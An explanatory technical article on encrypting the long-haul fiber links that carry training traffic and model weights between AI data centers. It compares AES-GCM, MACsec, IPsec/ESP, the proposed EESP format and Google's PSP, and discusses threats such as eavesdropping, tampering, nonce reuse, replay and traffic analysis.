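# Line-rate encryption of long-haul links between AI data centers

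## What travels between AI data centers, and what does encrypting it mean?

Line-rate encryption of long-haul links means encrypting all traffic between separate data centers without slowing the ports that carry it. A port's line rate is its full speed, now often 400 or 800 gigabits per second, and encryption counts as line-rate only if it keeps up with that speed for every packet size. Here, a long-haul link is any fiber connection between separate sites, from tens to thousands of kilometers long, although telecom engineers often reserve the term for the longer ones. Banks and cloud companies have long encrypted such links. AI companies now train single models across several sites, so the model, perhaps the most valuable file such a company owns, passes through cable in ground that the company does not control.

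### Why one training run needs several sites

A large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic, and a single site tends to run out of power before its owner runs out of chips. Epoch AI searched for spare capacity at existing US gas plants for *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The best location had about 800 megawatts, and a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run needed 23 sites. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months. Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer one large campus wherever they could get the power, since a distributed run has more points of failure and takes more engineering. Law can also force companies to split a run, and *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) gives the example of training data that must stay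 in one place for compliance reasons.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and in Atlanta are one working example. The Atlanta site began operation in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced on June 23, 2026 that the first Wisconsin facility was fully operational. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the Wisconsin site's computing equipment drew 369 megawatts in July 2026 and projects 2,263 megawatts for the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the company's reasons for building so far apart. Microsoft connected the sites with a dedicated optical network, the AI WAN (wide area network), using both new cable and repurposed cable it had bought years earlier.

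WhiteFiber, a much smaller company that rents out GPUs, has joined two sites in Georgia. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the sites are QTS data centers 83 kilometers apart, linked by 12 strands of dark fiber from the network operator Zayo. Dark fiber is bare glass that the customer connects to its own lasers. WhiteFiber put the link's capacity at 136 terabits per second, up from the 111 terabits it had reported from a test in July 2026.

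Microsoft and WhiteFiber both published detailed accounts of these networks without mentioning encryption. Readers can't tell from these accounts whether the links are encrypted, and the omission is not evidence that they are unencrypted.

### What crosses the link

The simplest way to split a training run is to give each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. At every step, each site computes a gradient, which has one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable values, or weights) giving the direction to change it. The sites then combine their gradients and all apply the same update. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes two ways to do this exchange, called gradient synchronization. With a parameter server, the machines send gradients to a central server and pull back updated parameters, so the weights also cross the network every round. With all-reduce,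 the machines exchange gradients directly and each updates its own copy.

In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber train a 72-trillion-parameter model and update it about every five seconds. For each update, each pair of neighboring sites has to exchange as much data as the whole model contains, which is 144 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Doing this in under a quarter of a second takes 6 petabits per second in each direction. At the same 16 bits per parameter, WhiteFiber's link could carry the gradient of a one-trillion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second.

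Methods such as DiLoCo cut the traffic by letting each site train alone for a number of steps and then send only the change in its weights. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo over long fiber links, with a hub that averages the changes and sends the combined update back to every site. The hub also sends an exact copy of the full weights from time to time, because transmission errors make the sites' copies drift apart. An eavesdropper who captured one full copy and every later update could add them together to reconstruct the current model, so updates deserve the same protection as the weights.

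Other traffic shares the link. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, an article produced partly with an AI tool, lists weights, datasets, checkpoints (saved snapshots from which a run can restart), control messages and optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). According to the article, pre-training, the phase that needs the most communication, typically runs within one site, and later phases run elsewhere. Microsoft described a more ambitious arrangement in which several sites work together on one model in nearly real time. The difference matters less for encryption than it might seem, because moving a later phase to another site also means copying the weights there.

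### The path of one packet

Suppose an accelerator in Atlanta has finished part of a gradient and the next step of the calculation happens in Wisconsin. The network card beside the accelerator reads the numbers from the accelerator's memory and cuts them into packets of a few kilobytes. It uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine write into a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. The card adds headers to each packet with the addresses that devices along the route read.

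Switches then carry the packet through the building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes a Fairwater site as having two tiers of Ethernet switches, with 800 gigabits per second between GPUs. At the edge of the site, a router picks the outgoing link. WhiteFiber uses a switch with a very large memory at this point. Haim explains in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* that training traffic comes in synchronized bursts and a signal to slow down arrives late over 83 kilometers, so the switch has to hold the excess in the meantime.

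A transponder then turns the electrical data into an optical signal that can travel long distances. It may be a separate box or a coherent pluggable module, which is a transponder small enough to plug into the router's port. Each transponder sends on its own wavelength, or color, of laser light, and a multiplexer combines many wavelengths onto one fiber. Epoch AI assumed 64 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second for a pair of fibers.

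Light weakens as it travels through fiber, so the operator has to amplify it along the way. According to Meta (2025), amplifier huts are usually 80 to 100 kilometers apart, unmanned, and often remote. WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link fits within one such span. Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier, so a route between them with a hut every 50 miles (80 kilometers) needs at least thirteen huts.

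An amplifier strengthens the light without recovering any bits, so it works identically on encrypted and unencrypted traffic and needs no key. Inside it, a pump laser energizes a short stretch of specially treated fiber, and the signal draws on that energy as it passes through. The amplifier also boosts the noise that arrives with the signal and adds some of its own. On a very long route the noise eventually becomes too strong, so the operator installs a regenerator, which converts the light to an electrical signal, recovers the bits and retransmits them with another laser. Whether the data is readable at the regenerator depends on where along the path the encryption begins and ends.

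At the far site, the packet goes through the same steps in reverse. A demultiplexer separates the wavelengths, a transponder turns the light back into electrical data, and the router, switches and network card deliver the numbers to the receiving accelerator's memory.

Network engineers sort these devices by layer:

- Layer 1 moves raw bits over a physical medium, here as light in a fiber, and is the layer of transponders and amplifiers.
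- Layer 2 moves frames, which are packets in an Ethernet wrapper, between two directly connected ports.
- Layer 3 moves packets across any number of routers toward an internet (IP) address.

Each layer has its own form of encryption. Optical-layer encryption works inside the transponder, MACsec in Ethernet ports, and IPsec in routers or network cards. An operator can also place a dedicated device, called an inline network encryptor, in the path of the link. In every case the traffic becomes readable again at the termination point, the device that decrypts it.

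### How AES-GCM works

Nearly all of these systems use the cipher mode AES-GCM. AES is a block cipher, which uses a secret key to turn any 128-bit block into another that looks random to anyone without the key. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a method for applying AES to messages of any length and detecting changes to them. Both ends first need the same session key K, the short-lived key that encrypts the traffic itself. The sender then processes each packet as follows.

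1. It picks a nonce N, usually 96 bits long, that it has never used before with K. In practice this is often a packet number that goes up by one each time.
2. It appends a 32-bit counter to the nonce, which gives a series of 128-bit counter blocks: N‖1, N‖2, N‖3 and so on.
3. It encrypts the counter blocks from N‖2 onward with AES. The results, laid end to end, form the keystream.
4. It combines the keystream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which flips each data bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Block i of the ciphertext is Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N‖i+1), where Pᵢ is block i of the data.
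5. It computes the integrity tag. Encrypting a block of zeros with K gives a secret number H. The sender splits the ciphertext, any headers that must stay readable and a record of their lengths into blocks X₁ to Xₘ, and computes S = X₁·Hᵐ + X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ + … + Xₘ·H in a special arithmetic on 128-bit numbers. The tag is S ⊕ AES(K, N‖1).

The receiver recomputes the tag from what arrived and discards the packet if the two tags differ. If they match, it generates the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores the data.

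This design suits fast hardware because no counter block depends on another. At 800 gigabits per second, 6.25 billion blocks pass every second, or several per clock cycle on a typical chip. A chip can run many AES circuits in parallel and even prepare keystream before the data arrives. Older modes such as cipher block chaining do not allow this, because encrypting each block requires the result of the previous one. A chip that stores several powers of H can also compute many terms of the tag's sum at once.

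This fast encryption is secure only if the sender never uses a nonce twice under the same key. If a nonce is reused, both packets get the same keystream, and an attacker can cancel it out by XORing the two ciphertexts. This leaves the XOR of the two original packets, so anyone who knows or guesses one of them can read the other. Even if the attacker knows neither packet, the XOR leaks some information because training updates are far from random. On a small simulated task, Reddy found that the exponents of the update values held under 4 bits of information each, while the common 16-bit format uses 8 bits for each exponent.

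Reusing a nonce does worse damage to integrity. Two tags made with the same nonce share the same final mask, and XORing them removes it, leaving an equation in which H is the only unknown. The equation has few enough solutions that an attacker can try them all. H stays the same as long as the key does, so an attacker who finds it can alter any packet sent under that key and compute a valid tag. A single restart that resets a packet counter to zero without changing the key can be enough to expose H.

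### Who might attack the link

The simplest attack is eavesdropping. A sharp bend in a fiber lets some light escape, and amplifiers commonly have a monitoring port that splits off a small part of the signal for technicians. Amplifier huts are not always private. In the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026), Michael Thomas of the construction company Network Connex described shelters with 17 to 200 racks and talked about rural internet providers connecting there. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but depending on the layer, an eavesdropper may still learn how much traffic flows and when.

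A second attacker cuts into the fiber and inserts equipment that receives the signal, alters the traffic and sends it on. Ordinary Ethernet checksums do not prevent this, because they involve no secret and the attacker can recompute them. Encryption without an authentication tag adds little protection, because with a keystream cipher, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. Reddy's simulations suggest that even a low error rate can ruin training. When one in a million bits of 16-bit updates flipped at random, all ten fine-tuning runs diverged in the first round. In a compressed format, training a small language model survived errors in one percent of the ordinary bits, but an error rate of one in a million in the scale factors shared by blocks of values ended the run. These simulations used random errors and models of at most about a billion parameters. An attacker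 who chose which bits to flip would presumably need fewer errors, and could aim for a subtly worse model, which is harder to notice than a crash.

With AES-GCM, the receiver drops altered packets, so tampering with the data only causes packet loss. Encryption cannot keep the link up, because an attacker who can insert equipment into a fiber can also cut it. Meta notes that the failure of a single amplifier site takes down an entire intercity route.

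The third attacker records encrypted traffic and waits for a way to decrypt it, most plausibly by breaking the key agreement that gave the two ends their session key. Recording everything would be expensive. WhiteFiber's link at full capacity carries about 1.5 exabytes a day in one direction, and its equipment spreads traffic over all the available paths, so a tap on one wavelength catches only fragments. But the attacker does not need everything. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which fit on one ordinary disk.

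## How does MACsec protect an Ethernet link?

MACsec (Media Access Control security) encrypts Ethernet frames between two ports. The sending port encrypts each frame before it leaves, and the receiving port checks and decrypts it. The equipment behind both ports therefore handles ordinary Ethernet. On the path from Atlanta to Wisconsin, the two ports would be on the routers at the edges of the sites. IEEE, which maintains the Ethernet standards, published MACsec in 2006 as 802.1AE. The current version is the 2018 edition with a 2023 amendment, according to IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE*.

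### One frame, field by field

An Ethernet frame starts with the MAC addresses of the destination and source, which identify ports on a local network. Next come a 2-byte EtherType (a code for what the frame carries), the data and a 4-byte checksum. MACsec leaves the two addresses in place, inserts a security tag after them, encrypts everything from the EtherType to the end of the data, and appends an integrity tag. IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2006) defined the fields in this order:

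| Field | Bytes | Purpose | Readable on the fiber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and source addresses | 12 | Delivery | Yes |
| MACsec EtherType (88-E5) | 2 | Marks the frame as MACsec | Yes |
| Control bits and association number | 1 | Show whether the payload is encrypted and which session key applies | Yes |
| Short length | 1 | Gives the payload's length if it is under 48 bytes | Yes |
| Packet number | 4 | Counts the frames sent under this key | Yes |
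| Secure channel identifier (optional) | 8 | Identifies the sending port | Yes |
| Payload, including the original EtherType | Varies | The data itself | No |
| Integrity tag | 16 | Reveals any change to the fields above | Yes |

The five fields from the MACsec EtherType to the secure channel identifier form the security tag, which is 8 bytes long without the identifier and 16 with it. Ethernet pads very short frames, so the receiver uses the short length field to find where the payload ends and the integrity tag begins.

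A draft amendment, IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2011), gives the example of a 54-byte frame carrying an IP packet, which grows to 86 bytes with both tags. If the link has only one sender at each end, the receiver already knows the secure channel identifier from the key agreement. The sender can then leave it out, so the frame grows by 24 bytes instead of 32.

MACsec can run without encryption, adding the integrity tag but leaving the payload readable. IEEE requires every compliant device to offer this mode, so an operator who turns on MACsec still has to confirm that it is encrypting the traffic.

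### Building the nonce

To keep nonces from repeating under one key, MACsec builds each 96-bit nonce from two fields of the security tag:

N = secure channel identifier (64 bits) ‖ packet number (32 bits)

In the example, N is 12153524C0895E81B2C28465. The identifier combines the sending device's 48-bit MAC address with a 16-bit port number. The ports at both ends of a link can therefore share a session key without producing the same nonce, even when both send packet number 1. The nonce includes the identifier even if the sender omits it from the frame. Each port increases its packet number by one for every frame. If the numbers run out before a new key arrives, the port stops carrying traffic, which causes an outage but prevents a repeated nonce.

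At 800 gigabits per second, a port sending only the smallest frames would use up all 32-bit packet numbers in under four seconds. Seaman (2011), in *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering*, proposed a 64-bit counter for this reason. Mick Seaman, who edits the standard, could not simply make the nonce longer, because the US standards agency NIST allows only 2³² messages per key with any nonce length other than 96 bits. The longer counter had to take its extra 32 bits from the identifier. In the extended version, the end that generates the session key assigns each port a 32-bit short identifier, and both ends mix in a 96-bit value called a salt:

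N = (short identifier (32 bits) ‖ packet number (64 bits)) ⊕ salt (96 bits)

The two ends normally compute the salt by taking a 96-bit identifier of the device that generated the key and XORing the key's serial number into the first 32 bits (Seaman, 2025, *Suggestion for amendment to IEEE Std 802.1AE*). Successive keys therefore get different sets of nonces. The salt does not have to be secret, because AES-GCM only requires nonces to be unique.

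IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEbw-2013* added the extended version to the standard as an option, allowing up to 2⁶⁴ frames per key. Sending that many minimum-size frames at 800 gigabits per second would take nearly 500 years.

The security tag still has room for only 32 bits of packet number, so the sender transmits the lower half and the receiver works out the upper half, using the rule in *The XPN recovery algorithm* (Seaman, 2012). The receiver keeps track of the lowest packet number it will still accept and gives a new frame the same upper half, unless the stored lower half starts with a 1 bit and the frame's lower half starts with a 0 bit. In that case the sender's lower half must have rolled over, so the receiver adds one to the upper half. For example, if the stored number has an upper half of 5 and a lower half of F0000000, a frame marked 00000010 gets an upper half of 6.

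If the receiver guesses wrong, it computes the wrong nonce and the frame fails its integrity check. This can happen after a long interruption, but the rule tolerates the loss of at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) consecutive frames. At 800 gigabits per second, sending that many frames takes 0.9 seconds at the smallest frame size, or about 45 seconds at 4 kilobytes each. After a longer loss, every later frame could fail until a key agreement message gives the receiver the sender's full count.

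### What the receiver checks

All the frames that one port sends belong to a secure channel. A channel runs in one direction only, so a link between two routers has two. Within a channel, the frames sent under one session key form a secure association. The receiver uses the two-bit association number in each frame's security tag to select the right key. It holds at least two keys at once, so the sender can switch keys between two frames without losing traffic.

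When a frame arrives, the receiving port works through these steps:

1. It looks for a security tag and discards the frame if there is none.
2. It checks that the tag is well formed, with a valid length and a packet number other than zero.
3. It finds the secure channel from the identifier and the session key from the association number. It discards frames that match no known channel or key.
4. It discards the frame if its packet number is below the lowest acceptable one.
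5. It rebuilds the nonce, recomputes the integrity tag and decrypts the payload. If the tags differ, it discards the frame.
6. It compares the packet number with the lowest acceptable one again.
7. It updates the lowest acceptable number, strips off both tags and delivers the original frame.

The port has to update its record (step 7) after the integrity check. Otherwise, an attacker could send one forged frame with a very high packet number, and the port would then reject all the genuine frames as too old. Step 6 repeats the comparison from step 4 because fast hardware processes many frames at once, and a frame that was recent enough at step 4 may be too old by the time its integrity check finishes. Seaman notes that designers can skip step 4 if their hardware can validate frames at full line rate.

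These steps describe the strict setting, which is the default. IEEE also defined two looser settings so that operators could introduce MACsec gradually, and both accept frames without a security tag. If an operator forgets to switch back to strict, the link encrypts its own traffic but still accepts untagged frames from an attacker.

The packet number comparison stops replay, in which an attacker records a genuine frame and sends it again later. A replayed frame passes the integrity check because nobody has altered it. The operator sets a replay window, W, and the receiver calculates:

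lowest acceptable number = highest number received + 1 − W

With the default replay window of zero, each frame must have a higher number than every frame before it. This suits a dedicated fiber, which delivers frames in the order they were sent. A larger window allows late frames, but MACsec doesn't record which numbers in the window it has already accepted, so an attacker can replay recent frames.

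### How hardware keeps up at 800 gigabits per second

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and the start marker and the gap between frames take up another 20. An 800-gigabit port can therefore carry up to 1.19 billion frames per second. *The Evolution Of Ethernet To 800G And MACsec Encryption*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes designs by the chip company Rambus, gives this figure. At that rate, a chip with a 1-gigahertz clock receives more than one frame per clock cycle. For each frame, the chip has to find the key, assign or check a packet number and update its counters.

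This bookkeeping makes small frames hard to process, but long frames put more load on the cipher. A 64-byte MACsec frame holds at most 24 bytes of payload, which takes two AES operations to encrypt, plus a third for the value that masks the integrity tag. At 1.19 billion frames per second, that is about 3.6 billion operations per second. With long frames, the rate approaches 6.25 billion because payload fills nearly all of the link's capacity. Designers lay out the rounds of AES as a pipeline, which accepts a new 16-byte block every cycle and finishes it some cycles later. At 1 gigahertz, seven parallel pipelines can keep up.

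The chip also has to move 100 bytes per cycle from one stage to the next. If each cycle could carry data from only one frame, a 101-byte frame would take two cycles and leave the second almost empty. A port receiving such frames at full speed would need about 1.65 billion cycles per second, but a 1-gigahertz clock provides only 1 billion. Rambus solves this with a segmented data bus, which lets the chip process several frames per cycle, so the end of one frame can share a cycle with the start of the next.

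Rambus now offers a MACsec engine for 1.6-terabit and 3.2-terabit ports, as a design that chipmakers build into their own switch chips, network cards or port chips. At 3.2 terabits per second, nearly five of the smallest frames would arrive per cycle of a 1-gigahertz clock. Rambus specifies the 1.6-terabit version for chips made with 3-nanometer technology and the 3.2-terabit version for 3 or 2 nanometers, with up to 64 ports sharing one engine. Rambus's figures are specifications, not measurements of a working port.

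### What an eavesdropper still sees

Someone tapping the fiber can still read the MAC addresses and the security tag, measure each frame's length and record when it passes. The addresses reveal little on a dedicated link, since every frame between two routers carries the same pair, but lengths and timing reveal more. Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022) point out in *ditto* that observers of encrypted links between data centers can infer which websites people visit or which videos they watch.

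Training traffic is probably easier to interpret than web browsing because it comes in regular bursts. The interval between bursts would show how long a training step takes. An observer who could watch all the wavelengths and guess the number format could estimate the model's size from the bytes in each burst. Gaps in the pattern would show when the run had stopped.

The 2023 amendment, which IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk* summarizes, lets the sender hide part of this by putting one or more original frames, addresses included, inside the encrypted payload of a new frame. Seaman (2022), in *MAC Privacy protection*, describes two ways to do this. A privacy frame wraps the original and can pad it to a standard length, which disguises its size but not when it was sent. A privacy channel sends frames of a fixed size at regular intervals and fills them with whole frames, pieces of frames or padding,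 so its traffic looks the same whether the link is busy or idle.

The privacy channel uses capacity and adds delay. On a dedicated fiber, the padding only fills time when the link would otherwise be idle, but the operator has to make the channel large enough for the biggest burst, or the gradients will be delayed. Meier and colleagues built a similar system, *ditto*, which pads packets and inserts dummy ones using programmable switches. In tests on 100-gigabit links, it added negligible overhead up to 70 gigabits per second of real traffic. A training run that fills the link during every exchange would exceed that rate.

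### Why MACsec works hop by hop

A router in the middle of a MACsec link could not route the traffic, because the destination's IP address is inside the encrypted payload. The router would also replace the frame's MAC addresses for the next stretch, and the next receiver would discard the frame because the integrity tag covers those addresses.

MACsec protects one hop at a time. *P4-MACsec* (Hauser, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes how each device decrypts a frame on entry and encrypts it again on exit. This lets every router apply its usual filters, and MACsec protects all Ethernet traffic, not just IP packets. The drawback is that the traffic is readable inside each router, so a route through three intermediate routers exposes it in three more places.

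Amplifiers, transponders and regenerators that work only at layer 1 do not count as hops, because they do not interpret the frames. With MACsec in the routers at both ends, a single hop can span from Atlanta to Wisconsin, and the regenerators along the way handle only encrypted data.

### Crossing a carrier's Ethernet service

A company without its own fiber can rent an Ethernet connection from a carrier. Ideally, the carrier's network acts as one hop, passing MACsec frames between the customer's two ports without decrypting them. But the carrier's switches still have to handle those frames, which can go wrong in several ways.

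MACsec normally encrypts a frame's VLAN tag, a short label after the MAC addresses that shows which virtual network the frame belongs to. This is a problem because carriers often use the tag to choose the circuit. Megaport, which sells such circuits, can carry MACsec if the circuit uses no VLAN tags or if the customer's equipment leaves them unencrypted, which some equipment can't do. Megaport supports MACsec at 10 and 100 gigabits per second, so a customer would need eight 100-gigabit circuits to match one 800-gigabit port. Leaving the tags readable also helps a site with many partners. A port that applies MACsec separately to each VLAN can protect hundreds of connections, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Industry Adoption Of Line-Rate Network Security Using MACsec*, another article promoting Rambus.

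The carrier's network can also drop key agreement frames, because by default the two ends send them to a reserved address that ordinary Ethernet switches do not forward. The two ends then never obtain a session key, and the link stays down even if it is configured correctly. Some routers let the operator choose a different address. *MAC Data Security* (Seaman, 2026) mentions another option, sending key agreement messages in frames with the MACsec EtherType and a reserved combination of control bits.

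Frames may also arrive out of order, because a carrier can split traffic over parallel paths or send high-priority frames ahead of others. With a replay window of zero, the receiver discards the late ones. Seaman estimated in 2012 that the largest practical window for a 100-gigabit link was about 2²⁷ frames, or roughly a second of the smallest frames. A window that large gives an attacker about a second to replay a frame. A 2017 amendment gives each priority level its own secure channel and packet numbers, so frames of different priorities can overtake one another while the window stays at zero. This does not help if frames of the same priority change order.

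MACsec fails on some carrier services because they do not deliver the original MAC addresses, which its integrity check covers. Seaman's 2026 proposal would keep most of the security tag but leave the addresses out of that check. According to IEEE 802.1's *July 2026 Plenary Session* (2026), the security group planned to seek approval in November 2026 to begin a formal project.

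## How do IPsec and network-card encryption protect traffic across routed networks?

IPsec encrypts IP packets instead of Ethernet frames, so routers can forward the traffic without holding a key. A company needs this when the path between two sites runs through routers that should not be able to read the data, such as a carrier's. A network card can also encrypt the packets before they leave the server. Google's PSP protocol and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, a new family of networking standards, are both meant for network cards.

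### The ESP packet

IPsec's format for encrypted packets is ESP (Encapsulating Security Payload), which Kent (2005) defined in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*. Between sites, operators usually run it in tunnel mode. A gateway at the edge of the Atlanta site, often a router, encrypts each whole IP packet and puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the gateway in Wisconsin. With AES-GCM, the new packet has these fields:

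| Field | Bytes | Purpose | Readable on the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer IP header | 20 (IPv4) or 40 (IPv6) | Delivery to the far gateway | Yes |
| Security parameter index (SPI) | 4 | Identifies the key and settings to use | Yes |
| Sequence number | 4 | Counts packets, to stop replay | Yes |
| Initialization vector | 8 | Supplies the changing part of the nonce | Yes |
| Original IP packet | Varies | The data and its real addresses | No |
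| Padding, padding length and payload type | 2 to 5 | Aligns the packet and identifies its contents | No |
| Integrity tag | 16 | Reveals changes from the SPI onward | Yes |

With IPv4, the tunnel adds 54 to 57 bytes to each packet.

The SPI points the receiver to a security association, which is the session key, settings and counters for traffic in one direction. The two gateways set it up with the IKEv2 key exchange protocol. That exchange also gives them a 4-byte salt, which the sender joins to the 8-byte initialization vector to make the 12-byte nonce. An 800-gigabit port sends about 24 million 4-kilobyte packets per second and would run out of 32-bit sequence numbers in three minutes. ESP therefore has optional 64-bit sequence numbers and transmits only the lower half of each, much like MACsec's extended numbering.

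Each router on the path removes the Ethernet header, reads the outer IP address, lowers a hop counter in the IP header and adds a new Ethernet header. ESP's tag remains valid after these changes because it does not cover the outer IP header. ESP traffic therefore stays encrypted inside every intermediate router, unlike MACsec traffic.

Someone tapping the fiber still sees the outer header and the first ESP fields. A captured packet in Huawei's *IP Packet Format* shows the addresses of both tunnel ends, the protocol number 50 that marks ESP, the SPI and the sequence number. An observer can use the sequence number to count packets, including those the tap missed, but cannot tell which of the thousands of machines at each site are communicating, because their addresses are encrypted. ESP's other mode, transport mode, saves the outer header by keeping the original IP header and encrypting only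 what follows, but this exposes the addresses of both machines.

### Hiding packet sizes

The length of an ESP packet normally depends on the length of the packet inside it. To disguise traffic patterns, the sender can add padding and send dummy packets, which the receiver discards. According to a draft revision of the standard, also titled *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, this generally works only if the tunnel hides the real addresses and carries enough traffic to mask individual flows.

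RFC 9347, an internet standard from 2023, goes further by sending packets of one fixed size at a constant rate, so the tunnel looks the same at all times. MACsec's privacy channel works the same way and has the same drawback for bursts of gradients.

Another drawback on long links is that a single lost tunnel packet can destroy parts of two original packets, because an original can start in one tunnel packet and end in the next. The receiver also has to put the tunnel packets in order before it can reassemble their contents. This is a poor fit for networks that deliberately deliver packets out of order, as AI networks increasingly do.

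### Why a tunnel fills only one path

Routers divide traffic among the many parallel connections between large sites. A router usually picks a path for each packet using a hash, a short number computed from the packet's addresses, protocol and port numbers. Packets of one flow have the same hash, so they take the same path and arrive in order.

RDMA over Ethernet normally travels inside UDP packets, whose headers contain port numbers, and senders vary the source port so that different connections take different paths. An IPsec tunnel hides those ports. Every packet in the tunnel has the same two outer addresses and the same protocol number, so routers treat the tunnel as a single flow. If sixteen 800-gigabit paths connect two sites, one tunnel uses only one of them.

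Some routers include the SPI in the hash, so opening more tunnels can spread traffic over more paths, but the spread is uneven. Sixteen tunnels hashed at random onto sixteen paths use only about ten of them on average, and some paths get two or three tunnels. Ordinary ESP can also travel inside UDP, but it uses the same source port as the key exchange, so its packets still look like one flow to routers.

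### Packet spraying and the replay window

Packet spraying is another way to fill parallel paths. The sender or the switches distribute the packets of one flow over many paths, and the receiver accepts them in any order. The reference page *Ultra Ethernet* gives the example of MRC, a protocol that Microsoft developed with NVIDIA and OpenAI.

Packet spraying conflicts with IPsec's replay window. IPsec and MACsec both reject any packet below the window, but IPsec also rejects duplicates inside it. A genuine packet that took a longer path can fall below the window, and IPsec then rejects it as old.

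At 24 million packets per second, a window of 64 packets covers 2.6 microseconds. Light travels through about half a kilometer of fiber in that time, so a path only slightly longer than the others is enough to cause drops. If two routes between Atlanta and Wisconsin differ by 100 kilometers, packets on the longer one arrive half a millisecond late, about 12,000 packets behind. RDMA then has to resend the dropped data, and the round trip alone takes at least 11 milliseconds over 700 miles.

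A larger window fixes this case. A record of 16,384 packets needs only 2 kilobytes of memory, and it doesn't weaken security because the receiver still rejects duplicates. The difficulty is that the parallel circuits decrypting a tunnel's traffic must all consult and update one shared record, and the circuits at the sending end must all take sequence numbers from one shared counter.

### A proposed successor to ESP

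The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IPsec, is working on a new format that deals with both problems. Klassert, Antony and Hopps (2026) describe it in *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*. The main addition is a 16-bit session ID in the unencrypted part of the header. It can divide one security association into up to 65,536 smaller ones, called Sub SAs, each with its own sequence numbers and replay window.

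The two ends agree on one root key, and each computes the key for Sub SA number *i* from it:

Kᵢ = KDF(K_root, i)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that produces new keys from an existing one. Because every Sub SA has its own key, two of them can safely use the same nonce. The sender can start a new Sub SA without another key exchange, and a device with little memory can recompute the key for each packet. However, a Sub SA's key cannot be replaced individually, so when one Sub SA reaches its limit, the two ends have to replace the root key and the keys of all the Sub SAs.

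EESP also lets each Sub SA use its own UDP source port, so a sender could open sixteen or more Sub SAs and rotate its packets among them. Routers would treat the Sub SAs as separate flows and spread them across paths. Each Sub SA's packets would stay on one path and arrive in order, so a small anti-replay window would be enough. This works only if the sender does the spraying. If the switches spray each packet independently, every Sub SA receives packets out of order and needs a large window again. Klassert and colleagues require support for a window of at least 64 packets and recommend larger ones at high speed, but they set no value for multi-terabit devices.

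Another option leaves the first part of the inner packet unencrypted so routers can use the real addresses and ports to choose paths. The integrity tag still covers that part. The draft describes this option as typical within one data center. On a long-haul link, it would remove much of the privacy that tunnel mode provides.

EESP is not yet a standard. Klassert, Antony and Hopps (2025) posted the first working-group version on April 30, 2025, and the version of August 31, 2026 still has a placeholder for its protocol number. Operators who need a finished standard can use RFC 9611 (2024), which lets two gateways negotiate several ordinary security associations for the same traffic. Klassert and colleagues object that many separate associations take longer to set up and are harder to manage.

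### Encrypting RDMA in the network card

Most encryption on the internet happens in software. A program encrypts its data with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and the network card sends the result. RDMA bypasses the processor, so it can't include this step. To encrypt RDMA traffic inside the server and still bypass the processor, the network card has to encrypt the data after splitting it into packets.

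RoCE, the common form of RDMA over Ethernet, produces ordinary IP packets, so IPsec can encrypt them without RDMA-specific support. Either the gateway at the edge of a site or a network card with an IPsec engine can do the encryption. For example, Linux's driver for NVIDIA cards can pass RoCE packets through the card's IPsec hardware.

The receiving card should hold back a packet's payload until it has checked the authentication tag, which comes at the end of the packet. An RDMA packet can write directly into memory, so a forged one could otherwise overwrite part of a gradient before the card rejected it. When a packet is lost, the sending card encrypts the data again with a new sequence number and nonce but keeps the same RDMA packet number inside.

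An IPsec card also has to store a security association for every machine it communicates with, or for every connection if each connection has its own key. The card looks up each arriving packet's SPI in this table. With a million connections, the 32-byte keys alone would take 32 megabytes, and the table would also need counters and replay windows. The card's chip has too little fast memory for that, and fetching keys from slower memory can delay packets.

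### How PSP avoids the key table

Google designed PSP (the letters stand for "PSP Security Protocol") for this problem, and Google Cloud reports using it both within and between data centers. The receiving card stores one master key and computes each connection's key from it when a packet arrives. To set up traffic in one direction:

1. The receiving server requests a key from its card. The card picks an unused SPI, computes K = KDF(master key, SPI), and returns the SPI and K.
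2. The server sends both to the other machine over a channel that is already secure, such as a TLS connection. PSP does not prescribe a particular key exchange.
3. The sending server keeps K in its own memory and hands it to its card along with each packet.
4. The receiving card reads the SPI from the packet, computes K again, checks the tag and decrypts the data.

Traffic in the other direction uses a key from the other card. The repeated calculation adds little work, because it takes only a few AES operations, while encrypting the data in a 4-kilobyte packet takes 256. The receiving card needs the same amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. The sending side stores a key for each connection in the server's main memory, which has plenty of room.

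PSP packets travel inside UDP, so the sender can give each connection its own source port and routers can spread the connections over parallel paths. PSP has no replay window, which makes it easier to spray a single connection's packets over several paths but leaves the protocol it carries to detect replayed packets. TCP uses 32-bit sequence numbers and timestamps for this. RoCE has 24-bit sequence numbers, and a single connection running at 800 gigabits per second would use all of them in under a second. An attacker could record a packet and replay it when its number was reused. RDMA under PSP therefore needs either a transport protocol with better replay protection or very frequent key changes.

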